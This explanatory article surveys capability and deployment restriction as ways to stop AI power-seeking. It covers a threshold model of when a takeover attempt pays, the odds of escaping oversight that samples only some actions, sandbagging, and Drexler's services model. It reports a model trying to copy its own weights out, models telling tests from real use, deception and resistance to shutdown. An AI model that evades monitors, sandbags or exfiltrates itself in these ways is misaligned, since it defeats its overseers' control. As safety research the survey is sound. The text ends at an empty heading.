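# Limiting what AI systems can do and where they are used as ways to prevent power-seeking

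## Practical alignment and three ways to pursue it

Capability restriction and deployment restriction are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from seeking power that its designers did not mean it to have. Capability restriction limits what the system can do. A developer might train it for a single task, remove some of its knowledge, or design it so that it does not act on its own. Deployment restriction limits the inputs the system receives once it is in use, the networks and accounts it can access, the actions it has permission to take, and the people who may use it. Developers can apply either one instead of, or in addition to, the more familiar approach of giving AI systems safe objectives.

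These methods address the worry that a capable system with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to correct it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, contains one of the best-known formulations of this worry. Carlsmith put the chance of such a system causing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith describes the estimate as subjective and highly unstable. Most of the terms below come from the report.

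### Misaligned behavior and power-seeking

Misaligned behavior is unintended behavior that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. A system meant to make money on the stock market may lose money because it misjudged a share price, even though its objectives are fine. Misaligned behavior often looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. The distinction is not always easy to draw, and Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous account of it. "Intended" is also a loose term, but the working assumption is that designers do not intend a system to lie, steal, harm people or resist being shut down.

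Most misaligned behavior would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the harm is limited to the grid. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into outside computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid. An AI system seeks power when its objectives lead it to actively try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. A system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing position allows, and it does not resist when people intervene.

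Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with two properties that make this kind of behavior a serious prospect. The first is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to choose actions for their expected outcomes. A person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco does this. A language model that writes a business plan on request does so only if it chooses its output to bring about some result. The second property is strategic awareness, which means that the world model a system plans with is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game.

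In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked at least one of the two properties. In the 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, including some about planning and awareness.

Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system with both properties and flawed objectives will often have some reason to seek it, though whether it would choose to depends on what it stood to gain and lose. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim that could be false. For instance, training might produce a grid system that plans cleverly for town A and never considers plans that involve seizing anything. Carlsmith thinks that would be hard to arrange, since the system would have to keep overlooking something it could work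 out from its own world model.

### Full and practical alignment

A system is fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any physically possible input. Many of these inputs will never occur. One of Carlsmith's illustrations is a bridge in Indiana hit by a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning in the same millisecond. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as text that a user types. Changing the system's internal parameters is not an input, so full alignment does not have to withstand it, just as a soldier's loyalty does not have to withstand brain surgery. The system also does not have to share its designers' values. A house-cleaning robot, for example, does not need political opinions, and a system that shuts itself down or asks for guidance when it meets something unfamiliar could still be fully aligned.

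A system is practically aligned if it does not behave in misaligned ways on the inputs it will in fact receive. The same system can therefore be practically aligned in one job but not in another. The faulty grid controller, for example, would be practically aligned in a region that never had those storms. Carlsmith holds that practical alignment is what people ultimately need. Full alignment is still attractive because people would not have to predict and control a system's inputs. Carlsmith also regards a system that would seize power in some possible situation as a warning sign about the project that built it.

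People disagree about how much safety the practical standard can deliver. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly all mental work) with such drives would take over and leave a world of no value to people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith agrees with much of this, accepting that a system free to shape the long-term future would need exactly the right motives and that current techniques cannot supply them. But Carlsmith sees no need to build such a system. One that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power can have odd motives, provided it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which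 are reliable enough for real use even though doctored pictures that would fool no human can fool them. The comparison is weaker where a single failure could be irreversible, and Carlsmith too calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems of this kind.

### The two-part task

Carlsmith splits preventing power-seeking in practice into two tasks. Designers must give the system objectives that do not lead to power-seeking on some set of inputs, X. Then they, or whoever else decides how the system is used, must keep the inputs it receives within X.

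If R is the set of inputs the system receives, safety requires every input in R to be in X as well. Designers can achieve this by enlarging X, shrinking R, or both. The grid controller shows the trade-off, even though its fault is not power-seeking. Suppose it works properly in all weather except the storms, so X includes everything but the storms. The operators can stay within X by handing control to human engineers whenever a storm approaches, but this fails if a forecast is wrong or a handover goes badly. If further training cures the fault for half the kinds of storm, X grows and there are fewer occasions for such mistakes. If training cures it for every possible input, the system is fully aligned and the restriction is unnecessary.

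Keeping R within X also requires knowing where X ends. Operators who didn't know about the problem with storms would have no reason to plan a handover.

### Objectives, capabilities and circumstances

Carlsmith names three levers for the task: a system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances.

Most alignment research concerns objectives, but there are several reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Developers usually steer a system with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system that pursues the proxy hard can fail to serve its purpose. One program, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure would not determine a system's motives, because training selects for behavior, and different motives can produce the same behavior. If every maze in training has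 a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go to the arrow when someone puts it elsewhere. Developers can correct that mistake after seeing it, but they can't safely test whether a powerful system would turn down a real chance to take control, as Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). They must infer the answer from tests in which no such chance exists. It is still unclear how far flaws in training would carry over to situations where the chance is real. Carlsmith finds that current models behave fairly well on unfamiliar inputs, though some have been willing to deceive people or resist being shut down.

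A second approach is to limit a system's capabilities. People can more easily predict and correct a less capable system, and it has more reason to cooperate because it would have a harder time getting or keeping power. Developers can try to leave out agentic planning or strategic awareness, or they can build a planner that is good at only one thing. A system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to Carlsmith much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. In the two-part task, removing an ability can enlarge X, since a system that cannot hack would be unable to gain power in many situations where a skilled hacker could. But narrow systems can still be dangerous. One that excelled only at hacking might copy itself across many computers, and one that excelled only at biology might design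 a virus.

A system's circumstances include the options it has and the incentives it faces. Running it on a computer with no internet connection removes some of its options for hacking. A system that expects to be caught if it lies, and to be worse off as a result, has an incentive to be honest. People use options and incentives to influence each other all the time. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for the work, keeps the company bank account out of reach and relies on the law to discourage theft. Deployment restriction is the part of controlling a system's circumstances that deals with inputs, access, permissions and users. How well it works also depends on the system's capabilities, because a Bob who was good enough at hacking would get into the account anyway.

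Carlsmith's 2025 essays group the approaches more simply, into motivation control and option control. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* treats a system's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment, so capability restriction and deployment restriction both count as option control. Carlsmith complains that the field has concentrated on two extremes, systems that would be safe with any amount of power and containment that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies usually work between these extremes, by making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

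### Bostrom's older distinction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly distinguished capability control from motivation selection. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), capability control limits a system so that it cannot threaten people whatever its motives, while motivation selection tries to ensure that its motives are benevolent or at least harmless.

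Bostrom's term "capability control" covers more than capability restriction. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on his chapter, lists its main methods. Boxing, which reduces contact between the system and the outside world, is a form of deployment restriction. Stunting, which limits the system's abilities or information, is capability restriction. Incentive methods arrange the environment so that the system benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that trigger a shutdown if it crosses some boundary.

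Bostrom recommended these measures only as a supplement to motivation selection. A boxed system has to interact with the world to be useful, and a strong one might infer a great deal from very little information. Developers may find that no degree of stunting makes a system both safe and useful. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom warned against expecting to keep "a superintelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever." According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he also held that either kind of control must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because imposing any limit afterwards may be impossible.

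The reading-group notes suggest that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly buy time until someone less careful builds an unrestricted system. They add that this may be too gloomy, because a restricted system might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one that people could trust, or might at least help bring about a more stable situation.

Carlsmith largely agrees with Bostrom's verdict, which is about superintelligence. A superintelligence is by definition much better than people at every kind of mental work, so nobody can build one without giving it broad abilities. But Carlsmith expects option control to be most promising for weaker systems, and hopes that these systems can help make later ones safe.

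For those systems, the value of a restriction depends on how much risk it removes, which experiments can sometimes establish when argument cannot. It also depends on how much competitiveness a developer or user loses by accepting the restriction, whether in performance, speed, price or market position. A restriction binds only those who adopt it, and limits on capability tend to go out of date as the most advanced systems improve. So even when a restriction is effective and barely reduces competitiveness, it remains unclear who would have to adopt it to reduce the danger, and whether they would.

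## When seeking power would pay for an AI system

A restriction can make a harmful action impossible for an AI system, which Carlsmith calls controlling its options, or make the action not worth the risk, which he calls controlling its incentives. Both depend on limits on the system's abilities. Bob the contractor, for example, would have less to fear from the law if he were better at avoiding detection.

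Weaker systems have more reason to cooperate because power is harder for them to get. Carlsmith notes that people also respond to how hard something is to get. Few devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely returns are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

### A threshold for making the attempt

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) breaks the choice of whether to seek power into parts. In a 2025 essay, he illustrates a simpler version with an employee who is thinking of stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. She puts her chance of getting away with it at about 50%. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run under a false identity. Failure might mean only wasted effort, or the police might catch her. Her alternative is to keep working at her job, so her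 decision depends on how much she likes it as well as how much she wants the money.

A small model can express this choice. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the value that an AI system places on a successful attempt to gain power, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and C the value of its best cooperative option. Let p be its own estimate of the chance of success. If the system weighs outcomes by their probability, an attempt pays when

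pS + (1 − p)F > C.

As long as success is worth more to the system than failure, this gives a threshold for p:

p* = (C − F) / (S − F).

The attempt pays only if p is above p*. The table shows how the threshold responds to changes in the other terms.

| Case | S | C | F | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Better cooperative option | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Worse failure | 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.8 |
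| Less valuable success | 75 | 60 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the starting values, the employee would stay honest, because a theft with a 50% chance of success is worth 50 to her and the job is worth 60.

### Which terms the restrictions change

Restricting a system's capabilities mainly lowers p, since a system that cannot hack or persuade has fewer ways to succeed. It can also lower S, because a less capable system can do less with any power it gains.

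Restricting deployment lowers p by limiting access and making it easier for people to catch a bad action in time. The oversight needed depends on how many bad actions the system must take. In an example from Carlsmith, a system needs five bad actions to copy itself out of a company's computers, and overseers check one action in a thousand. Even if every check is accurate, the system escapes with probability 0.999⁵, or about 0.995. To bring that below the starting threshold of 0.6, the overseers would have to check about one action in ten, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. They would also have to act on what they found before the system finished.

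Restrictions also affect which routes to power remain. Training may have given a system a strong aversion to lying, which Carlsmith calls an inhibition. If the operators close every route that does not involve lying, the system can seek power only by acting against that aversion. Suppose this lowers the value it places on the attempt by 20, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. With the starting values, S falls to 80 and F to −20, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

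A restriction can also lower C, the value of cooperating, if it takes away something the system's objectives lead it to value. Suppose new limits cut p, the chance of success, from 0.7 to 0.5 but also cut C from 60 to 40. An attempt is now worth 50, which is still more than cooperating, so the system still has a reason to try.

### How growing capability undoes a restriction

Better capabilities raise p. With the starting values, a system with a 50% chance of success would cooperate, but a successor with a 70% chance would not. Raising C to 80 would keep the successor cooperative, but not a later system with a 90% chance. For a system with a 99% chance, the developer would have to raise C to 99 or lower F to −3,900 to bring the threshold up to the system's chance of success.

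As p approaches 1, the value of failure stops mattering and the choice depends only on whether S is greater than C. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses this point to reinterpret the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which mostly assume a system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system need not worry about failing and can probably find a route that avoids its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to make seeking power worthwhile.

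Bostrom imagines a system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that a takeover attempt would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk of the system being shut down and its paperclip destroyed. In the threshold model, C is close to S because the system already has nearly everything it wants. If S is 100, C is 99.5 and F is 0, the threshold is 0.995, so a 1% risk of failure is enough to deter the system.

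An AI system's capabilities can also grow after release. A system that learns during use might acquire a skill that gives it a new way to gain power, just as a person might learn to hack into bank accounts. Carlsmith expects this growth to be easier to control if the system's internal parameters stay fixed, and harder if the system remembers past events and keeps learning while it works.

### Rewards and penalties

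Developers can try to raise C directly by rewarding cooperation. Although they may not know what a system values, they can offer things that are useful for many objectives. Carlsmith suggests limited control over a secure set of computers, or a say in what happens to future copies of the system. These offers look most promising for systems too weak to seize power, since a system that could easily take over could take the reward without cooperating. They also look most promising for objectives that a small amount of resources would largely satisfy, since a system that always wants more would need much larger rewards.

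The reward must improve the cooperative option more than it improves the rogue one. Developers can make the reward depend on behavior that people can check. For example, a developer might promise a reward and amnesty to any system that admits it deliberately underperformed on a test. The system could prove this by doing the task properly. Some rewards favor cooperation even if every system gets them. Legal protections, for instance, are of little use to a system after a takeover that destroys the legal system.

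A promise must also be believable. Suppose a developer offers a reward worth 20, but the system thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving it. With the starting values, C rises to 70 instead of 80, so the threshold is only 0.7. Developers damage their credibility because their safety tests often rely on fake situations and false offers. In one experiment at the AI company Anthropic, researchers offered to deploy a model, and to have it spend at least three-fifths of its time coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal. As Carlsmith understands it, the company did not follow through. One suggested remedy is a communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive the system. Short-term promises about how a company will treat its own system are easier to keep than promises about the distant future.

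Penalties work on F, but Carlsmith has moral concerns about threatening systems that may matter morally, and also fears a world in which powerful agents routinely threaten one another. Carlsmith is more open to withholding a reward that was meant for cooperation, much as a customer might stop paying a plumber who steals.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that extra penalties would deter much. A misaligned system already expects its owners to shut it down or retrain it, so F is about as low as it can go.

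Another objection, made by Sekatskaya (2026) in *Against Coercion*, is that control by threat gives AI systems a reason to deceive, because a system can avoid the penalty by hiding its objectives. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues told Claude 3 Opus about training that conflicted with its existing values. In one setting where the model had an opportunity to copy its own parameters out, it tried to do so 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% in baseline scenarios without that information. This fits the threshold model, in which the prospect of retraining lowers the value of staying put. But the experiment tested one model in scenarios that the researchers built, and Sekatskaya's conclusion that control in general must fail goes well beyond that evidence.

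### Deals and legal standing

Some authors want the law to make cooperation more beneficial. Salib and Goldstein describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. For humans, "attacking" includes shutting a system down or retraining it. Current law treats AI systems as property, and a company whose system shares 40% of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to attack it.

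Salib and Goldstein do not think a right against arbitrary shutdown would fix this. Such a right benefits AI systems only by making people worse off, and people could not credibly promise to honor it as the systems improved. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. A system might trade a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from each exchange, so both would have more and more reason to keep the peace. In the threshold model, the prospect of future trade raises C.

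Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They rely instead on many small contracts that ordinary courts can enforce. Even then, the game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual attack, and each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. A government might also tax AI systems so heavily that their rights became worthless. Salib and Goldstein think this unlikely because it would destroy the gains from trade, and they point out that few governments tax foreign companies that heavily.

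Property also makes its owner more powerful. Suppose that rights raise C from 60 to 80, but that the wealth a system builds up raises p from 0.55 to 0.85. The value of an attempt then rises from 55, which is below the old C, to 85, which is above the new one. To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights only on condition that systems don't use their wealth to become more dangerous, and would withhold any right to self-improvement, free replication or comprehensive privacy. They intend the proposal for systems of roughly human ability, and concede that it would do little good once people had nothing left worth trading for.

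An AI system could have legal standing and still be switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law on balancing rights and on fair procedure would allow a system with rights to be shut down temporarily. It also argues that a system without rights might be less inclined to cooperate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced systems an incentive to cooperate, and notes that people can take a system offline temporarily without permanently harming it.

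Whether any of this would work depends on how much a misaligned system would value what people can offer. Readers who commented on Carlsmith's framework disagreed sharply about this. One thought cooperation would be worth almost nothing to such a system, because its values would barely overlap with ours and people could not credibly commit to sharing the future with it. If C and F are both zero, the threshold is zero as well, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Another thought a system could get most of what it wanted by selling its labor and buying things lawfully, without the losses and risks of a war. If that makes C 95, the threshold is 0.95. Nobody knows which view is closer to the truth for future systems, so relying on deals alone would be unwise.

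### Where the threshold model fails

The model assumes a system that plans, cares about the results and judges its chances reasonably well. Some systems will not fit. A system might be able to plan without its behavior coming from a plan, or it might never consider a plan that would have served it well. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to gain power and use it. Other systems could value power for its own sake, and their behavior would be hard to predict from what power is useful for.

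A system can also misjudge its chance of success, since the p in the model is its own estimate. If it wrongly believes that it has a 70% chance, it may make an attempt that is almost certain to fail, and people could be hurt. Secret security measures can stop such an attempt but cannot deter it. A system that underestimates its chances may cooperate only until it corrects its estimate.

Much harm involves no such calculation. The faulty grid controller from the previous section can do damage without seeking power. Incentives would help only if the controller took them into account when it acted, but taking away its control of the grid during storms would help regardless. This is an advantage of restricting options over offering rewards or threatening penalties.

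Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and the welfare of others also matter. The claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity is stronger still.

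Thorstad's main targets are mathematical results that seem to support the stronger claims. The best known is from Turner and colleagues (2021), who modeled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined a state's power as roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there if it acted optimally, averaged over the rewards it might face. Suppose one state offers all the options of another, or an exact copy of them, and possibly more. They proved that, among all the ways of shuffling the rewards between states, the first state has more power than the second at least as often as it has less. Shutdown is a state that leads nowhere else, so for most arrangements of rewards the best policy avoids it.

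Thorstad objects that developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them at random. To show how much the argument depends on counting states, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favor entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, but then we also can't learn much from counting states about whether it would avoid shutdown. If the agent would enter Dreamland, developers could easily fix the problem by giving it one.

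This criticism weakens the case for expecting every capable planner to seek power, but whether a particular system would find cooperation more attractive still depends on its values and circumstances. Carlsmith has since moved some way toward the critics' view. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes the 2021 report as "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the detailed trade-offs a system would face.

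### Arguing that a system is unable to cause harm

Developers can avoid many of these uncertainties if they can show that a system could not cause a given harm even if it tried. In the threshold model, this argument from inability means showing that the real chance of success is close to zero, so S, C and F hardly matter. The argument also covers systems that do not plan, as long as they could not cause the harm by accident either.

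To make the argument, a developer has to specify the harm, work out which abilities it would require, and show that the system lacks at least one of them. Frontier AI companies already test for dangerous capabilities. The simplest method is to ask the system to perform a relevant task. A system that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it. The system may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers may have used a flawed benchmark or lacked the right data to train it for the task.

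Carlsmith suggests checking test results against predictions. Researchers can estimate what a system should be able to do from its size, its training data and its other skills. If it does much worse than predicted, they have reason to suspect sandbagging. The reliability of this check depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

Developers can also test the system's surroundings. If escaping from a company's computers would take five steps, a team of attackers can try each step separately, so that no success leads to a real escape. A failed attack is again only partial evidence that the surroundings are secure, because an AI system just as capable as the attackers might still think of something they missed.

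AI systems may also recognize that they are being tested. Sekatskaya cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found that Claude models internally represented test scenarios as "fake" and "fictional" before writing any text. Internal states linked to "threat" and "survival" also appeared when researchers introduced a notice of imminent shutdown. Sekatskaya takes this as proof that the models treat their own continued operation as a core preference, but it might only show that they understood the notice. Still, a system that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each, which makes its poor performance on a dangerous task harder to trust.

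Current evaluations therefore support only fairly narrow claims of inability. They can give good evidence that one version of a system, with a given set of tools, could not do a particular task even when testers tried hard to get it to. That evidence does not apply to a more capable successor, or to the same system after someone gives it better tools or more training. Salib and Goldstein class the AI systems of early 2026 as too weak to compete with humans, but their example is GPT-4, which people could turn off instantly and which OpenAI has since retired. Developers have to argue inability again for each new system, and they can no longer do so once a system succeeds at the tested tasks.

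## Dividing work among specialized systems

Developers could automate many tasks by building a specialized system for each one, rather than a single system that can do them all. Each system would then need only the abilities its task requires, and developers could leave out the rest. They can more easily argue that a system is unable to cause some harm if they build it for only one kind of work.

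Carlsmith thinks specialization could help even with systems that plan and have strategic awareness. Suppose his cancer-research system works out that it would make faster progress with more computing power than its owners will give it. A general system could hack into a data center, persuade an employee to help, or make enough money on the stock market to rent more computers. The cancer system is bad at hacking, persuasion and investing, so it has little reason to try.

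Real jobs are hard to divide cleanly among specialized systems. A research system that writes its own software has some of a hacker's skills, and one that recruits patients for a trial has to be somewhat persuasive. Specialization also has practical drawbacks. Carlsmith points out that a phone's flashlight and camera are worse than the best separate ones, but people still carry the phone. Separate systems for email, scheduling and travel are harder to coordinate than one personal assistant, and a company that redesigns its factory may have to replace its specialized robots.

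### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler developed the proposal in much more detail. He argued against the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own.

The model's basic unit is the service, which Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system, for example, receives a text, produces a translation and stops. Knowing a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology would help it translate, so Drexler wants to limit what it uses its knowledge for rather than how much it knows. If developers train it to use little computation as well as to be accurate, training will discourage any computation that does not improve the translation, including planning for what should happen in the world next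 year.

Carlsmith's cancer system is safer because it lacks certain abilities. A translation system might have learned how people break into computers, but it does not seek power, because power would not help it finish the translation. In the threshold model, the value of a successful attempt, S, is no greater than the value of cooperating, C, so an attempt is never better than cooperating. Shah notes that a service could still have a reason to seek power if the power would be useful before the service's time ran out.

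Nobody could build every service in advance, but services can also develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to automate operating room scheduling. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, then build and test a scheduler. After its release, they monitor it and use staff feedback to improve the next version. The scheduler itself can't do any of this development work. AI might improve very quickly as services took over more of the research, but no system would be rewriting itself.

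General intelligence then belongs to the collection of services. If no service exists for a task, the collection can make one, so it can eventually do whatever a general system could, although no single service can. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services and argues that a general agent would add little of value.

The model also gives people places to intervene. Services exchange information through channels that engineers define, so overseers can check what information a service has received even if they cannot interpret what happens inside it. People can keep the important strategic decisions for themselves. Drexler, who does not claim that this would make AI safe, warns that services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that a combination of services might begin to behave like an agent.

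### Whether services could compete with a general system

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services could remain both safe and competitive, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can match a unified agent.

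Some tasks may be impossible to divide. While writing the criticism, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing during the writing. It is unclear how one service could develop this understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. An advanced system might still have parts, as the human brain does, but Ngo expects a system that learns its own division of labor to outperform one whose parts must have jobs that people can specify. Many services would also need the same mental abilities, and it might be more efficient to build these into one system that learns new tasks quickly.

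Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah therefore expected services to arrive first, but expected a general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Language models have confirmed much of this criticism. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023, Drexler admitted that he had expected specialized systems, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that general systems would be too complex, and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. But he also found that developers could easily adapt a general model to a narrow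 role through instructions or further training, and in that sense people were still using AI as a set of services.

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) makes an economic case for real specialists. Training cost is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text is itself proportional to the number of parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the large one.

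By the same arithmetic, each of the 100 models needs a tenth as much text as the large model, so together they need ten times as much. If they share text to reduce this total, they will contain less knowledge between them than their combined number of parameters suggests. It is also hard to find people who can build specialized models. The people who know enough about cardiology to train a good cardiology model work in hospitals and rarely have the technical skills, so AI companies have found it easier to build larger general models. *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that AI assistance will reduce these difficulties, and that large models will increasingly coordinate smaller ones.

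Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), is sympathetic to this view but lists several questions that Drexler says little about. One is when people would want agents even if capable systems without agency were available. Another is what to make of the trend toward very large models, which leaves only a few companies able to compete.

### How specialized systems can combine into a planner

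Even if specialized systems can compete with general ones, a group of them may plan much as a single system would. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans for which the first predicts high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems.

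None of the four systems individually pursues the company's goal of making money lawfully. The first only makes forecasts, and the third only predicts what the judges would think. But the company built them to plan as a group, and together they amount to an agentic planner. If the forecasts cover the effects of buying a rival or winning over a regulator, the group also has strategic awareness.

The group can go wrong even when each member does its job well. Suppose the second system generates 10,000 plans that would be profitable but illegal, and the third catches 99% of them. That leaves 100 illegal plans. If they are more profitable than the legal ones, the company will carry one out. That plan might mislead regulators while sounding harmless as written, even though no one gave any of the systems the goal of deceiving anybody.

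People could do some of this work themselves. A board could read each plan before the fourth system received it, which would be a useful check if the board sometimes rejected plans. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people as the systems become faster and more sophisticated. Ngo predicts the same for the chief executive, who serves no purpose once they can't improve on the systems' advice. The remaining systems might then be given an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

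Unfamiliar tasks pose a related problem because something has to decide which services to combine. Ngo argues that an overseer service would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out complicated plans. Such a service would be hard to keep bounded, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. *Orchestrating Intelligence* suggests that a coordinator mainly needs to know what to ask for, so developers could filter its training data and give it only selected tools. But it also concedes that a coordinator with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources.

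Wei Dai raised another difficulty in the discussion below Shah's summary. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service might finish on time and still return a plan that involves human extinction and deceiving anyone who might prevent it. A person who read the plan would reject it, but someone in a hurry to build an agent might send it straight to other machines. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would be part of the plan, not goals of the service itself. This seemed to Shah to make them easier to find and fix, though Shah could not really say why.

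Drexler's more recent answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is to organize AI systems the way institutions organize large projects. Several systems propose rival plans, others criticize them, people choose, and separate systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets. Collusion would be difficult because the competitors and critics have opposing roles. Carlsmith's company could add systems that look for illegal plans the third one has missed, and let the board choose among the remaining plans. This would probably catch more bad plans, but only at companies willing to pay for the critics and wait for the board.

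Groups can also form without anyone designing them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which agents delegate work to one another until the network is generally intelligent. In a small example, a coordinator asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyze the trends, and then writes a financial report that no single agent could have produced. The paper warns that people may not immediately notice when a network becomes generally intelligent, and suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.

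Testing each system separately would not be enough. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of drug synthesis, in which each step may be harmless but the whole sequence is illegal. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since even 100 systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Danger from a single skill

Some specialized systems would be dangerous on their own. Besides the self-copying hacker and the virus designer, Carlsmith mentions a system that controls automated weapons and one manipulative enough to swing an election.

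Hacking may be the hardest case for specialization, because an AI system that is good at it can steal much of what it lacks, including money, computing power and access to AI systems with other skills. Researchers have already described an AI worm that copies itself across a network. When one copy fails to break into a computer, others try different approaches, and defenders have no central machine to switch off. A system that designs biological viruses still needs a laboratory, or a person who has one, so much depends on who is using it. A system that operates weapons needs no other skill, but people can decide not to connect it to weapons.

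The cancer example avoids this problem because it includes only skills that have little to do with medicine. The problem does arise with biology, because a system with enough knowledge of cells to cure cancer may also have much of the knowledge needed to design a virus.

One reply is that a dangerous skill is easier to guard if only a few systems have it. Operators could keep those systems offline and choose their users carefully, while everyone else used harmless ones. *Orchestrating Intelligence* makes a similar point about isolating and monitoring critical capabilities. But it notes that risky capabilities need not be in large models from highly visible developers. A small group could train a small model that specializes in a dangerous subject, and a government that watched only the largest AI projects would miss it.

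### Today's multi-agent products

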